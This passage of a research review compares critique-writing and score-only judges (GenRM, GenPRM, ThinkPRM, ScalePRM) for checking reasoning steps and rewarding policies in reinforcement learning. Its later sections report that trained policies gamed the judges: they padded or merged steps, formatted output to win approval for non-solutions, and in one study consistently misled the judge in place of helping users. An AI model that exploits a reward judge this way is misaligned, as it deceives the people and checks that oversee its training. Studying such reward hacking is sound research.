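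Importance also differs from hallucination. The self-check that found the sign error was very important, but it was only a suspicion and contained no claim that a judge could mark as false. Du and colleagues point out that a step can even be logically necessary and still have no importance in their sense. If a model is strong enough to reach the right answer from any point in its reasoning, writing down a required intermediate result does not change its chances of doing so.

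A false step can make the right answer more likely. The Moon landing (1969) and the fall of the Berlin Wall (1989) are 20 years apart. In the invented answer with two cancelling errors, one in eight continuations from the step with the wrong date reached the correct answer, and nearly all continuations from the false subtraction did. The subtraction therefore has an advantage of almost 0.875. A judge of hallucination should give it the worst possible score, even though a judge that rewards progress towards the right answer should give it one of the best.

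## GenRM and GenPRM: a one-word verdict against a written check

In HaluSearch, the two judges learned from different scores, so the critique-based judge may have done better only because its scores were better. Mathematics problems with known answers allow a cleaner comparison, because a program can label each training solution right or wrong by its final answer, and both kinds of judge can learn from the same labels. Zhang and colleagues at Google DeepMind did this with GenRM, a pair of judges they described in a 2024 preprint and published in 2025.

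GenRM's score-only judge reads a problem, a complete solution, and then the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" It is trained on equal numbers of right and wrong solutions to answer "Yes" after the right ones and "No" after the wrong ones. Its score is the probability of "Yes", because best-of-N selection requires ranking the solutions. If the judge would answer "Yes" to nine of 16 solutions, the word alone would leave those nine tied, but probabilities such as 0.97 and 0.81 can separate them.

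The critique-based version, GenRM-CoT, first writes a critique that goes through the solution line by line, and then answers the same question. Write *x* for the problem, *y* for the solution and *c*₁ to *c*ₖ for K separately sampled critiques. The final score is

(1/K) · Σ P(Yes | x, y, cᵢ), summed over the K critiques,

with K = 32 by default. The paper calls this majority voting, although it averages probabilities instead of counting verdicts.

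Both versions are also trained to write correct solutions. Their training loss is the loss on verdicts (and critiques, if any) plus λ times the loss on solutions, with λ = 1/4 for grade-school mathematics. This improved both kinds of judge, but giving solutions too much weight made the score-only judge worse again.

### Where the training critiques came from

Gemini 1.0 Pro, a Google model from 2023, wrote the training critiques for the grade-school problems. The team prompted it to grade each solution as a mathematics teacher would, and gave it a second solution that reached the right answer. They then discarded every critique whose final verdict was wrong. The judge is not given the second solution in training or in use.

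Keeping only critiques with correct verdicts would not have been enough without the second solution, because a guessed verdict is right half the time. Suppose the critique writer understands 60% of the solutions and guesses on the rest. Half of the guesses pass the filter, so a quarter of the surviving critiques (0.2 out of 0.8) are right by luck. A judge trained on these lucky critiques learns to write plausible comments that have no bearing on the verdict.

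Showing the critique writer a correct solution made a large difference. With a 7-billion-parameter judge choosing among 16 answers, Zhang and colleagues got 91.7% of grade-school problems right when the judge had learned from critiques written this way, and 87.8% when the writer had not seen a correct solution. A score-only judge of the same size reached roughly 88% to 90%, as read from the published plot, so writing critiques gave no advantage when the judge had learned from critiques written without a correct solution.

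### A discount on two services

One of the grade-school problems shows the kind of fault a critique can expose. Tim cancels a $60 cable package. He takes Netflix for $10 a month, plus Hulu and Disney Plus, which normally cost $10 each but come with a 20% discount as a bundle. How much does he save? The solution under review applied the discount to $10, which gave $8 for the bundle, $18 in total and savings of $42. The two bundled services actually cost $20 before the discount and $16 after it, so Tim pays $26 and saves $34.

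The classifier judge gave this solution a score of 0.999. The critique-based judge wrote out the calculation of the bundle's price, got $16 and marked the step as incorrect. Its average score over 32 critiques was 0.0015. One approving critique would have added about 0.03 to that average, so all 32 must have rejected the solution.

The faulty step correctly calculates 80% of $10 as $8. Its error is overlooking the word "each" in the question. The training critiques often give an expected result beside each step, and a judge that has learned to do the same must calculate the price itself before it can approve the step's price. Zhang and colleagues chose the example to illustrate their method, so it doesn't show how often critiques prevent a wrong verdict in this way.

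### Results on three kinds of problem

The team tested the judges on two string-handling tasks, on GSM8K (a standard set of grade-school word problems) and on 500 harder problems from MATH. They gave exact best-of-N results only for the critique-based judge and plotted the others. The last column shows how many times fewer answers the critique-based judge needed to match the classifier judge.

| Test | Single answer, no judge | Best-of-N with critiques | N | Reduction in answers needed |
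|---|---|---|---|---|
| String tasks | 5.0% | 45.3% | 32 | 1.5 times |
| GSM8K | 73.0% | 93.4% | 16 | 1.2 times |
| MATH, after training on GSM8K | 28.0% | 44.6% | 32 | 6.4 times |

The string tasks are to sort words alphabetically and to join the last letters of several words. A program wrote the training critiques for these, so they contained no errors. The judges trained on lists of two to four words and were tested on lists of five or six. The score-only judge did about as well as the classifier or slightly better. The critique-based judge beat both and came close to a perfect judge, one that picks a right answer whenever the 32 candidates include one. The tasks suit the critique-based judge well, because a longer list only means more comparisons of neighbouring words, each as easy as before.

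On GSM8K, the score-only judge again roughly matched the classifier, and the critique-based judge did slightly better than both. There was little room for a larger gap because even the weaker judges solved about nine problems in ten.

The MATH result is the most impressive, because none of the judges had trained on problems of that difficulty. Judging from the plots, the classifier and the score-only judge both stayed below 40%. The critique-based judge matched the classifier's 32-answer result with only five answers. On their project page, Zhang and colleagues add that it led at every level of difficulty and did especially well in algebra and precalculus.

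Another test used four sets of mathematics questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models. The critique-based judge led the classifier by 0.5 points on elementary mathematics, 1.3 on high-school mathematics, 3.1 on college mathematics and 3.5 on abstract algebra. This pattern is consistent with critiques helping more on harder problems, but the last two sets have only 100 questions each, so those leads amount to three or four questions.

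### How much comes from writing and how much from voting

These results compare one pass of the score-only judge with the average of 32 critiques, so they don't separate the effect of writing a critique from the effect of averaging.

A problem from the MATH test shows the effect of averaging over critiques. A solution converts the description of a line into the form y = mx + b and gets b = −23/2, but the correct value is −13. The classifier scored the solution 0.827, and the critique-based judge scored it 0.4375. The judge's score is exactly 14/32, which suggests that 14 critiques approved the solution with near certainty and 18 rejected it. A user who sampled only one critique would have had a 44% chance of seeing the wrong solution approved. The score also suggests that averaging probabilities gives nearly the same result as counting votes, because the probability of approval is usually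 close to 0 or 1 once the critique is written.

On GSM8K, most of the gain seems to have come from voting. With the 7-billion-parameter judge, a single greedily decoded critique led to about 89% correct answers, judging from the plots, which is no better than the score-only judge's 88% to 90%. Averaging 32 critiques raised the figure to 91.7%. On college mathematics, by contrast, one critique already beat the classifier's 53.0%, and 32 raised the result to 56.1%.

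Voting doesn't fully explain the trained judges' advantage, though. Zhang and colleagues also prompted Gemini 1.0 Pro to judge solutions without special training, again with 32 critiques for each. It did worse than their trained judges, which were smaller and had learned from critiques that Gemini had written. Running a score-only judge repeatedly doesn't improve its results, so a fairer comparison would have been with the average of several such judges from separate training runs, but the paper doesn't include one.

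### From whole solutions to single steps

GenRM judges whole solutions, so its training and tests reward the right verdict whatever the reason behind it. One published critique correctly rejects a solution but misses the step where it goes wrong. In the problem, a toy brand came out 20 years ago, when John was twice as old as Jim, and John is now 28. The solution uses x for Jim's age at that time and 2x for John's. It then gives their ages "20 years ago" as x − 20 and 2x − 20, which subtracts the 20 years a second time, and ends with Jim aged 44. The critique marks this step and the next three as correct. It objects only to the final step, then solves the problem from scratch, gets 24 and rejects the solution.

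The verdict was right, and the average score was 0.0000, but a reader trying to find the error would have looked in the wrong place. In their preprint, Zhang and colleagues describe this second attempt as a habit that the judge learned from its training critiques. They consider it useful because the judge can still reach the right verdict when the line-by-line check has failed. It is a drawback for finding hallucinated steps, because verdict accuracy then overstates how well the judge locates errors.

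In *GenPRM*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained judges to give a verdict on every step and tested them on ProcessBench, where the judge must name the first wrong step. They compared a direct "Yes" or "No", a written critique, and a critique followed by a short program that the system runs before the judge decides.

Zhao and colleagues labelled steps from rollouts, but replaced the hard label with a ratio. They divide the success rate after the step by the success rate before it, and approve the step if the result is at least 0.8. In the Berlin Wall example, one rollout in eight still reached 20 after the false date. If the policy model normally answers the question correctly 90% of the time, the ratio is 0.125 / 0.9 ≈ 0.14, so the step fails, although its hard label would be 1. The false subtraction that follows still passes because it raises the success rate.

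To guard against such cases, the team had Alibaba's QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from 2025, check every step with a critique and a program. They kept a solution only if QwQ-32B's verdicts agreed with all the labels from rollouts, which removed about 51% of the data and left 23,000 examples. The corrected labels raised the finished judge's ProcessBench score with a single critique only slightly, from 73.2 with hard labels to 75.2.

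### What the critique adds and what the code adds

The table gives average F1 scores on ProcessBench for judges with 7 billion parameters. All results except the direct verdict average eight samples.

| What the judge learned to write | What it wrote in the test | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | Verdict only | 60.0 |
| Code | Code, not run | 64.2 |
| Code | Code, run | 69.6 |
| Critique | Critique | 78.8 |
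| Critique and code | Critique only | 79.3 |
| Critique and code | Critique and code, not run | 79.9 |
| Critique and code | Critique and code, run | 80.5 |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from the critique. When the judge already writes a critique, writing and running a program adds 1.2 points, half of which comes from writing the program without running it. On the Olympiad problems, the judge trained only on critiques scored 80.5, compared with 78.4 for the full system. Code helps much more when the judge writes no critique, with running the program adding 5.4 points.

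Still, running a program can expose an error that a critique misses. In one published case, a solution replaced cos 86° with sin 2°. The correct replacement is sin 4°, because cos(90° − x) = sin x and 86 is 90 minus 4. The critique approved the step and wrongly stated that 86° is 90° minus 2°. The program then reported that the two values differ. The judge first attributed the mismatch to the way the program compared the values, and after a second failed comparison, to rounding. It rechecked the identity and found the mistake only after writing out both values, 0.0698 and 0.0349.

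These experiments also separate the effect of writing a critique from the effect of voting more clearly than GenRM's do. The direct verdict scored 60.0, a single critique with code scored 75.2, and the average of eight scored 80.5, so writing added about 15 points and voting about 5. On the MATH portion, a single critique with code improved both halves of the score. It raised the share of flawed solutions in which the judge found the first error from 55.9% to 74.6%, and the share of correct solutions the judge accepted from 80.0% to 87.0%.

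Voting can also make a judge worse. The smallest judge, with 1.5 billion parameters, found the error in 37.0% of flawed solutions to grade-school problems with one critique, but in 34.8% when eight critiques were combined. When most critiques miss an error, they outvote the occasional one that catches it.

The 15 points probably overstate how much critiques help in general. Both judges learned from the same 23,000 examples, but the direct judge saw only one word per step, while the critique-based judge also learned from QwQ-32B's explanations. A classifier judge of the same size from Alibaba, trained on about 344,000 examples, scored 73.5 without writing anything. GenPRM scores less than two points higher with a single critique. The starting model also matters, because Zhao and colleagues used models that DeepSeek had trained to reason at length before answering, and asking them for an immediate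 verdict goes against that training.

Critiques can show the policy model what to fix, which scores cannot. Zhao and colleagues gave two policy models the trained judge's critiques of their rejected steps and had them revise their solutions. Over three rounds, average accuracy on four sets of mathematics problems rose from 45.7% to 51.5%. When the policy models worked from their own critiques, it reached only 46.1%. The larger improvement is indirect evidence that many of the judge's critiques identified real faults, since repairing an invented fault does not help the policy model.

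### Learning from few labels

If critiques teach a judge more than bare labels do, a judge trained on critiques should need fewer examples. Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Process Reward Models That Think* by training a judge, ThinkPRM, on only 1,000 critiques covering about 8,000 steps.

An earlier version of QwQ-32B wrote the critiques. The solutions came from a collection that OpenAI released in 2023, in which people had labelled every step. Khalifa and colleagues kept a critique only if it gave a clear verdict on each step, matched the human label every time and was at most 4,096 tokens long. The synthetic critiques they kept cover 8,000 human-labelled steps.

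This filter is much stricter than GenRM's. A critique of a faulty solution has to reject the right step and approve the ones before it, which is hard to do by chance when the average solution has nine or ten steps. The filter is weaker on sound solutions, where a critique that approves everything will pass, and only 625 of the roughly 8,100 step labels mark an error. To test whether the stricter filter helped, the team trained a second judge on critiques filtered only by the final verdict. A search guided by that judge found fewer correct answers, even though it was trained on 128,000 critiques and the first judge on 65,000.

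Khalifa and colleagues mainly compare ThinkPRM with a judge that started from the same model and was trained on the whole OpenAI collection of about 712,000 step labels. They call this judge discriminative, which usually means a classifier, but they trained it to predict a plus or minus sign after each step, so it is close to a score-only judge. ThinkPRM beat it by up to 8 points on the two hardest parts of ProcessBench. With the smallest models, ThinkPRM also led by about 5 points when the judges guided a search on 100 MATH problems.

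ThinkPRM's ProcessBench scores, 87.3 and 85.7 for the 14-billion-parameter version, are higher than GenPRM's but not directly comparable, because the two teams measured different things. Khalifa and colleagues seem to have graded only whether ThinkPRM accepted or rejected each solution, since random guessing gets 39.1 and 32.7 on their measure, far more than it could if the judge had to name the wrong step. ThinkPRM's results are therefore good evidence that critiques improve verdicts, but weaker evidence that they help a judge locate the error.

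ThinkPRM needs only about 1% of the labels, but that figure understates how much training was involved. Its 1,000 critiques averaged 1,037 tokens each, which makes about a million tokens of training text, while the rival judge learned from 712,000 single-token labels. ThinkPRM also started from a model that could already reason about mathematics, and part of what it learned was how to finish a check and give a verdict. Before training, the 14-billion-parameter model failed to produce a usable verdict on 13% to 19% of solutions, often because it got stuck in a loop or tried to solve the problem itself. After training, that share was 2.3%, and for the 1.5-billion-parameter model it fell from over half to about 2%.

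Two of ThinkPRM's remaining faults are a problem for anyone who wants a score for each step. Khalifa and colleagues found that its probabilities cluster near 0 and 1, so they are a poor measure of uncertainty. They also found that after it rejects one step, it becomes more likely to reject later ones. If a solution contains one false statement followed by five sound deductions from it, ThinkPRM may report six hallucinated steps instead of one.

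All of these judges are built on models that are now old. GenRM used Google's Gemma models from 2024, with 2 to 9 billion parameters. GenPRM and most versions of ThinkPRM used small models that DeepSeek released in early 2025, and the largest ThinkPRM used a preview version of QwQ-32B from late 2024. Even GenPRM's best result, 82.6 with 32 billion parameters and eight critiques, is below o1-mini's 87.9. The gaps between formats were measured on small judges from that period and may differ for current models.

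### From arithmetic to facts

The findings should carry over best to hallucinations that a judge can detect from the text it is given. A judge can check for faulty deductions line by line in an answer about history or law, just as it can in algebra. The findings plausibly also apply to steps that conflict with a supplied text. The Hulu solution misread the question, and checking a step against a document requires much the same comparison as checking that solution against its question.

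Running code doesn't help a judge check facts unless the code can query a source. In the Berlin Wall answer, a program can expose the false subtraction, but it needs the true date to check the first step. If the judge has the wrong date, 1991, it will write that into the program, which will then confirm the error. Voting cannot correct the date either if the judge always gets it wrong.

The method of producing training critiques may even do harm here. GenRM's critique writer had a correct solution, so it could confidently state the expected result of each step. The trained judge can learn to calculate those results in mathematics, but it can only recall facts. A judge trained on thousands of critiques that confidently state dates may learn to supply a date even when it can't recall the correct one. HaluSearch's critique-based judge was trained on critiques of this kind. None of the three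 mathematical studies could have detected this problem.

Labels are also harder to get for factual answers. Rollout-based labeling already marks some false steps in mathematics as correct, and in factual answers it will also mark as correct any false statement that isn't used to reach the final answer. A person or a system with access to sources has to check each statement separately.

The closest thing to a factual test in these studies is a set of 86 graduate-level physics questions, which require knowledge as well as calculation. ThinkPRM, though trained only on mathematics, beat the judge trained on 712,000 labels by 8 points, or about seven questions. When Khalifa and colleagues trained ThinkPRM on 65,000 mathematical critiques instead of 1,000, it improved on mathematics but got somewhat worse on other tasks.

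## ScalePRM: different winners in testing and in training

The comparisons so far all changed more than the format. HaluSearch's two judges were trained on different scores, and ThinkPRM was trained on a thousand critiques while the judge it was compared with was trained on 712,000 labels without critiques. In *SPARK*, whose system is also called ScalePRM, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) came closer to changing only the format. They trained a score-only judge and a critique-based judge from the same 14-billion-parameter model, using the same labelling methods for both. The score-only judge was better at finding the first wrong step in a solution. But when the judges supplied the reward for training another model, the model trained with the critique-based judge solved more problems.

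### Labels by majority vote

The main labelling method uses no human annotators and no answer key. The team had Qwen2.5-14B, an Alibaba model, write eight solutions to each of 8,000 mathematics problems. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, then checked each of the 64,000 solutions 16 times, for a total of about a million checks. In each check, the model explained what it found in every step, marked the step correct or incorrect, and ended with a verdict on the whole solution. A majority vote across the 16 checks decided each step's label. The program then randomly picked one check that agreed with the vote on every step to use as the training example.

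For example, one solution from the checking prompt calculates in six steps how much Tim must deposit to have $60,000 after five years in an account that pays 7% a year, compounded quarterly. Step 4 gives 1.0175²⁰ as 1.41907, but the correct value is 1.41478. Step 5 divides 60,000 by the wrong number, and step 6 rounds the result to $42,354 instead of $42,409.

In an invented example, nine of the 16 checks reject steps 4, 5 and 6, four miss the error in step 4 and reject only steps 5 and 6, and three approve everything. Step 4 is labelled "incorrect" by nine votes to seven, and one of the nine checks that rejected it becomes the training example. The team also tried voting only on the final verdict. The solution would then fail by 13 votes to three, and the program would pick one of the 13 rejecting checks at random. The judge would have a 31% chance (four in 13) of being trained to accept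 step 4.

Voting helps a lot if each check is usually right and the checks err independently. If each check has a 70% chance of labelling a step correctly, a majority vote of 16 is right about 93% of the time and tied about 5% of the time. If each check has a 40% chance of catching a certain error, the majority catches it only 14% of the time.

Another variant improves a single check instead of collecting 16. The checking model writes an assessment, criticizes it, and merges the two into a revision. It does all this without special training, whereas DeepSeekMath-V2, a later system, trains a second judge to review critiques.

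The critique-based judge learns to write the whole selected check. The score-only judge learns to write only the check's list of "correct" and "incorrect" labels and its final verdict, without the explanations. Both judges therefore benefit from labels that a model gave after writing out its reasoning, a control that HaluSearch lacks.

The vote determines the labels but doesn't check the explanations for them. In the Tim example, the model assessment in the prompt marks step 5 incorrect but attributes the error only to the number carried over from step 4. The division in step 5 is also wrong, since 60,000 / 1.41907 is about 42,281. A critique-based judge that trains on such an assessment learns a correct label with an incomplete explanation.

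The same assessment marks step 6 incorrect, although it describes the rounding as right. Labels made this way count errors carried over from earlier steps as well as new ones. That doesn't matter on ProcessBench, where only the first error counts, but a judge that learns to label steps this way will overstate how many introduce a hallucination.

### The score-only judge finds more first errors

The table gives average F1 scores on ProcessBench for both judges under each labelling method.

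| How the team made the labels | Score-only judge | Critique-based judge |
|---|---|---|
| One check | 63.9 | 59.8 |
| One check, revised after self-criticism | 65.8 | 62.1 |
| One check, with the correct answer supplied | 66.4 | 63.2 |
| 16 checks, vote on the final verdict | 66.6 | 65.0 |
| 16 checks, vote on the final verdict, then self-criticism | 66.9 | 63.7 |
| 16 checks, vote on every step | 67.5 | 65.7 |

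The score-only judge leads in every row, by 1.6 to 4.1 points. It also leads in 21 of the 24 comparisons on individual problem collections, including all 12 on the two collections with Olympiad-level problems. In GenRM, by contrast, critiques helped more as problems got harder.

The smallest gaps could be due to chance. With 3,400 test solutions, the gap between two judges has a standard error of very roughly one point, and each score seems to come from a single training run. The 4.1-point gap in the first row is less likely to be due to chance. All six rows use the same test solutions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement across six separate experiments would be.

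The score-only judge may lead partly because all of its training loss comes from labels, while most of the critique-based judge's loss comes from imitating explanations. The quality of those explanations also matters, because bad checks do more harm to a judge that has to reproduce their text. Step voting raised the critique-based judge's score by 5.9 points over a single check, but the score-only judge's by only 3.6. Adding self-criticism after a vote lowered the critique-based judge's score from 65.0 to 63.7, while slightly raising the score-only judge's. The merging prompt's instruction to use "transitional, reflective, and thinking words" may have given the critique-based judge more style to imitate without better reasoning. Rahman and colleagues did not test these possible causes separately.

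In contrast, GenPRM gained about 15 points from written critiques. But it started from models already trained to reason at length and used 23,000 training examples, while ScalePRM's judges started from an ordinary instruction-following model and used 63,000. Critiques may therefore help most when labels are scarce or the underlying model already reasons in writing.

### A correct answer helps less than a vote

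Labels made with the correct final answer supplied beat those from a single unaided check, by 2.5 points for the score-only judge and 3.4 for the critique-based one. Labels from a vote on every step, made without the answer, did better by another 1.1 and 2.5 points, although the 1.1-point gap could be due to chance.

A checker can use the correct answer to see whether a solution's final answer is right, but it still has to work out which steps are sound. If the final answer is right, the checker may approve every step, including errors that cancel out. If it is wrong, the checker has to find the faulty step and may reject a sound one. The first mistake is a particular risk on hard problems, where solutions often reach the right answer through wrong steps.

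*LUCID* (2026) found a related bias in OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, which judged almost 595,000 reasoning steps. Among steps in the last fifth of a solution, the model marked only 59.9% as correct, although 92.1% were. One explanation *LUCID* offers is that the model confuses whether a late step is sound with whether the final answer is correct.

The ScalePRM comparison is not quite even, because it compares 16 checks made without the correct answer to what appears to be a single check made with it. Sixteen checks with the answer, and a vote on every step, might do better than either. The result also covers only the case where the judge sees the answer alone. HaluSearch gave its labelling model the correct answer too, but that model scored whole answers, and knowing the correct answer helps more directly with that than with judging steps.

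A full reference solution is more helpful because a checker can compare each step with it. *SPARE* labels the steps of a solution by aligning them with those of a reference solution, which led to better judges and better policy models on four sets of problems. One set, MuSiQue, contains factual questions that require several pieces of information. GenRM's critique writer benefited from a correct solution in the same way.

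### The result reverses in training

In reinforcement learning, the policy model writes answers, a judge or program rewards them, and training makes highly rewarded answers more likely. Rahman and colleagues first taught Qwen2.5-Math-7B to mark off its steps and final answer, then trained it with reinforcement learning on 17,000 problems. The policy wrote 16 solutions to each problem. A solution got a reward of 1 if the judge's final verdict was "Yes" and the format was valid, and 0 otherwise.

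The training method, called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each solution with the other 15. If *r* is its reward, its advantage is

A = (r − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards).

Suppose the judge approves four of the 16 solutions. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each approved solution has an advantage of 1.73 and each rejected one has an advantage of −0.58. Training raises the probability of the approved solutions and lowers that of the rejected ones. If the judge approves all 16 or none, the policy learns nothing from the problem.

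The team ran this training with each judge and with a ground-truth reward, which checks only whether the final answer matches the answer key. With one answer per problem, average accuracy over six benchmarks was 47.4% after training with the critique-based judge, 44.1% with the score-only judge and 43.9% with the ground-truth reward. Most of the table gives averages over 16 answers per problem, which are less noisy.

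| Test set | Before reinforcement learning | Score-only judge | Critique-based judge | Ground truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 78.2 | 81.4 | 83.6 | 82.5 |
| AIME 2024 | 9.6 | 18.1 | 26.7 | 22.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 6.7 | 12.9 | 22.7 | 15.8 |
| AMC 2023 | 48.0 | 58.8 | 62.2 | 56.3 |
| OlympiadBench | 31.8 | 35.3 | 38.4 | 36.1 |
| Minerva Math | 33.6 | 35.1 | 37.3 | 35.2 |
| Average, 16 answers per problem | 34.6 | 40.3 | 45.2 | 41.4 |
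| Average, one answer per problem | 34.5 | 44.1 | 47.4 | 43.9 |

The repeated answers strengthen the case for critiques. The critique-based judge's lead over the score-only judge grows from 3.3 points to 4.9, and the score-only judge drops slightly below the ground-truth reward. The AIME tests show why single answers are unreliable. Each test has only 30 questions, so with one answer per question, the critique-based judge leads the score-only judge by just one question on each.

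The one-answer scores for AMC 2023 may come from two different versions of the test. The score-only judge's 62.5% is possible on a test of 40 questions but not 83, and the critique-based judge's 66.3% is possible on 83 but not 40. Without AMC, the critique-based judge still has the highest one-answer average, at 43.6%, compared with 40.9% for ground truth and 40.4% for the score-only judge.

### Explanations the team tested

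Random rewards do not explain the gains in this setup. *Checking the Checkers* describes an earlier experiment in which randomly assigned rewards raised the same policy model's MATH-500 accuracy by 21.4 points, nearly as much as correct rewards did. Rahman and colleagues therefore trained a policy with rewards decided by coin flips. Its average accuracy on MATH-500 and the two AIME tests stayed at about 29.7%, compared with 41.1% after training with the critique-based judge and 38% with ground-truth rewards.

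To test whether step-by-step judging helps the policy even without explanations, the team trained a third judge that gave only a verdict on the whole solution. With this judge, the policy reached 33.5% accuracy on the three tests, almost the same as the 34.0% with the score-only step judge. Listing step labels before the verdict added very little, so most of the critique-based judge's advantage seems to come from the explanations.

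Because the judges learned from majority votes, the team also tried using a vote directly as the reward. The policy was rewarded for agreeing with the most common of its own 16 answers. At first this worked about as well as ground truth, but after 150 updates the policy had learned to give the same wrong answer every time, and its accuracy collapsed. A separately trained judge avoids this failure because its verdict doesn't depend on how many of the policy's answers agree.

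Even with these controls, the policy may have seen some of the test problems before. A study covered in *Checking the Checkers* found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of a problem, could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of MATH-500, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. Such familiarity should raise accuracy under every reward, so it is a weaker explanation for the differences between judges. The critique-based judge's lead is also largest on AIME 2025, which took place after the policy model's release.

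### Explanations that remain open

The test and the training may have required different abilities. ProcessBench requires a judge to name the first wrong step, but the reward used only the final verdict. A judge that rejects a bad solution for the wrong reason therefore fails the test but still gives the right reward. On the problem about John and Jim, for example, GenRM missed the faulty step but solved the problem again and rejected the solution. The critique-based judge could therefore be worse at locating errors and better at judging whole solutions. Comparing the judges' final verdicts on the policy's own solutions would test this.

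The kinds of errors the judges make may matter too. Let ρ⁺ be the share of wrong solutions that a judge accepts and ρ⁻ the share of right ones that it rejects. If its errors are random, *Checking the Checkers* gives the strength of the training signal as

J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻.

With ρ⁺ = 0.20 and ρ⁻ = 0.15, correct solutions get an average reward of 0.85 and incorrect ones get 0.20. The difference, J, is 0.65. The policy still learns in the right direction, though usually more slowly than with a perfect judge.

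The formula fails when the policy can learn what triggers a false approval, because it then produces more solutions that the judge wrongly accepts, and ρ⁺ rises during training. A score-only judge always gives the same verdict on a given text, so its mistakes are repeatable, whereas a critique-based judge's verdict can vary between sampled critiques. In one experiment covered by *Checking the Checkers*, a policy did not learn to exploit a false approval that occurred only half the time. Critiques might protect training partly by making some mistakes less predictable, but Rahman and colleagues did not test this.

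It is also surprising that any judge can do better than ground truth. One reason could be that an answer key rewards faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) documents this problem in models' solutions to Olympiad problems. A judge that rejects such solutions could teach the policy sounder methods, but the ScalePRM results measure only final answers, so they don't show whether the policy's steps became more accurate.

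Part of the critique-based judge's lead over ground truth could also come from mistakes by the program that compares answers with the key. It may reject "3 hours" when the key has "180 minutes". Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, found that such programs recognized only 78% of the correct answers to problems from Skywork-OR1, the collection that ScalePRM's training problems came from. Those answers came from a stronger model, and the programs made fewer mistakes on answers from weaker models, so the share of correct answers rejected in ScalePRM was probably smaller. In a separate training experiment, letting a small language model review the rejected answers raised accuracy by 2.3 points. Such mistakes wouldn't explain the critique-based judge's lead over the score-only judge, which could also accept answers in unusual forms.

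### When a test score predicts training results

Tests of judges can still be useful despite this reversal. *PRIME* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether judges check both the reasoning and the answer, found that a judge's test accuracy was closely related to the later performance of the policy trained with it. Accuracy explained 93.7% of the variation in performance for policies with 8 billion parameters and 92.0% for those with 14 billion.

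Judge quality also made a large difference in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). A policy trained with a weak judge reached its best score on a medical test after 200 updates and had lost a quarter of its gain by update 450. A policy trained with a stronger judge was still improving when training ended. The weak judge had agreed with a panel of reference models on 76% to 82% of assessments, and the stronger one on 92%.

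The judges in these studies vary widely in quality. The two ScalePRM judges were less than two points apart on ProcessBench, so other differences between them could have decided which did better in training. *PRIME* also tests reasoning and answers together, which is closer to what a reward has to measure than identifying the first wrong step.

### Policies learn to exploit the judge

The ScalePRM rewards worked only with strict rules on the form of the answer. Without these rules, the policies learned to arrange their output so that the judge approved solutions that did not solve the problem, and written critiques did not prevent this. With either step judge, the reward reached its maximum within 50 to 100 updates, while accuracy on the mathematics tests fell to nearly zero. The judge that gave only an overall verdict also failed, but not until about update 400.

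The policies also exploited rewards that depended on the number of steps. When the reward included the share of steps that the judge approved, they padded solutions with trivial steps. When the formula instead divided credit by the number of steps, they merged the whole solution into one step. In both cases, the policy could change its reward by dividing its text differently, even if the mathematics stayed the same.

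A different formula made better use of the step labels. It starts with the advantage from the final verdict and keeps it only where the step label agrees with it. Correct steps can keep a positive advantage, and incorrect steps a negative one. All other steps get zero, so training does not penalise correct steps in disfavoured solutions or reward incorrect steps in favoured ones. On MATH-500 and the two AIME tests, this raised average accuracy to 44.0%, from 41.1% with the final verdict alone. Without a penalty on the number of steps, it also encouraged padding, because the judge failed to detect most errors in very long solutions.

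This is the study's best evidence that the critique-based judge's step labels are useful in training. The main results depend on those labels only through their influence on the verdict.

### Reasoning judges in general chat

A second controlled study, *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), found a similar reversal outside mathematics. It used general chatbot requests, which usually have no answer key. A large OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, scored responses from 0 to 9, and the researchers treated its scores as the standard. They then trained smaller judges to predict those scores, either directly or after written reasoning. These were, in effect, score-only and critique-based judges of whole responses.

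The policies trained with most of the reasoning judges kept improving by the large model's standard. Every policy trained with a direct judge eventually got worse by that standard, even as its own judge gave it nearly perfect scores. Larger direct judges delayed the decline but did not prevent it.

Test scores did not predict which judge would train the better policy. On a scale where 100 means perfect agreement with the large model, a direct judge with 14 billion parameters scored 87.8, or 89.7 when it also had written criteria for each request. Policies trained with either version declined. A reasoning judge with 4 billion parameters scored 85.9, but a policy trained with it did very well by the large model's standard. As in ScalePRM, the judge that did slightly worse in testing gave the better training result.

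When Liu and colleagues skipped the stage in which the small judges imitated the large model's reasoning, the policies declined much as they had with direct judges, even though the judges still wrote reasoning before scoring. The length of the reasoning also mattered. A judge that wrote about 43 tokens before its score agreed less with the large model than one that wrote nearly 1,000, and the policies trained with it were more prone to exploit it.

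When the team read the responses, they found that the policies had earned their high scores by misleading the judge instead of helping the user. One policy consistently used the same deceptive strategy in the 100 responses they inspected. The strategy worked on the large model even after the team rewrote the judging instructions to warn against it. It also worked on GPT-4.1, the judge in a widely used public benchmark, where the policy's answers beat a stronger model's in about 90% of creative writing comparisons.

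The small judges may have learned the large model's weaknesses along with its reasoning, so that both overrated the same outputs. If so, the large model's scores are weak evidence that the policies improved. ScalePRM's evidence is stronger on this point because it compares final answers with known solutions, so persuasive writing cannot change the result.

### When a direct verdict is safer

Huang and colleagues found a case in which the direct judge was more reliable during training. Their judges had the easier task of deciding whether a final answer matched an answer key. Training a small judge to write its reasoning before its verdict improved its accuracy on a fixed test. But after about 450 updates, the policy trained with this judge had learned to get credit for meaningless answers. With a direct-verdict judge, the rewards stayed very close to those of GPT-4o, the reference judge, until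 the end of training.

Huang and colleagues suggest that text in the policy's answer can steer a judge's written reasoning towards approval, whereas a direct judge has no intermediate text to steer. The direct judge also had twice as many parameters, was trained differently and was more accurate to begin with, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of written reasoning. But the result is a reason not to assume that reasoning makes a judge harder to exploit.

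This result may differ from ScalePRM's because the tasks differ. Checking whether two answers match often takes little work, so written reasoning may bring little benefit, and it adds an opening for manipulation. Without an answer key, a judge has to solve part of the problem to reach a reliable verdict, and writing gives it room to do so.

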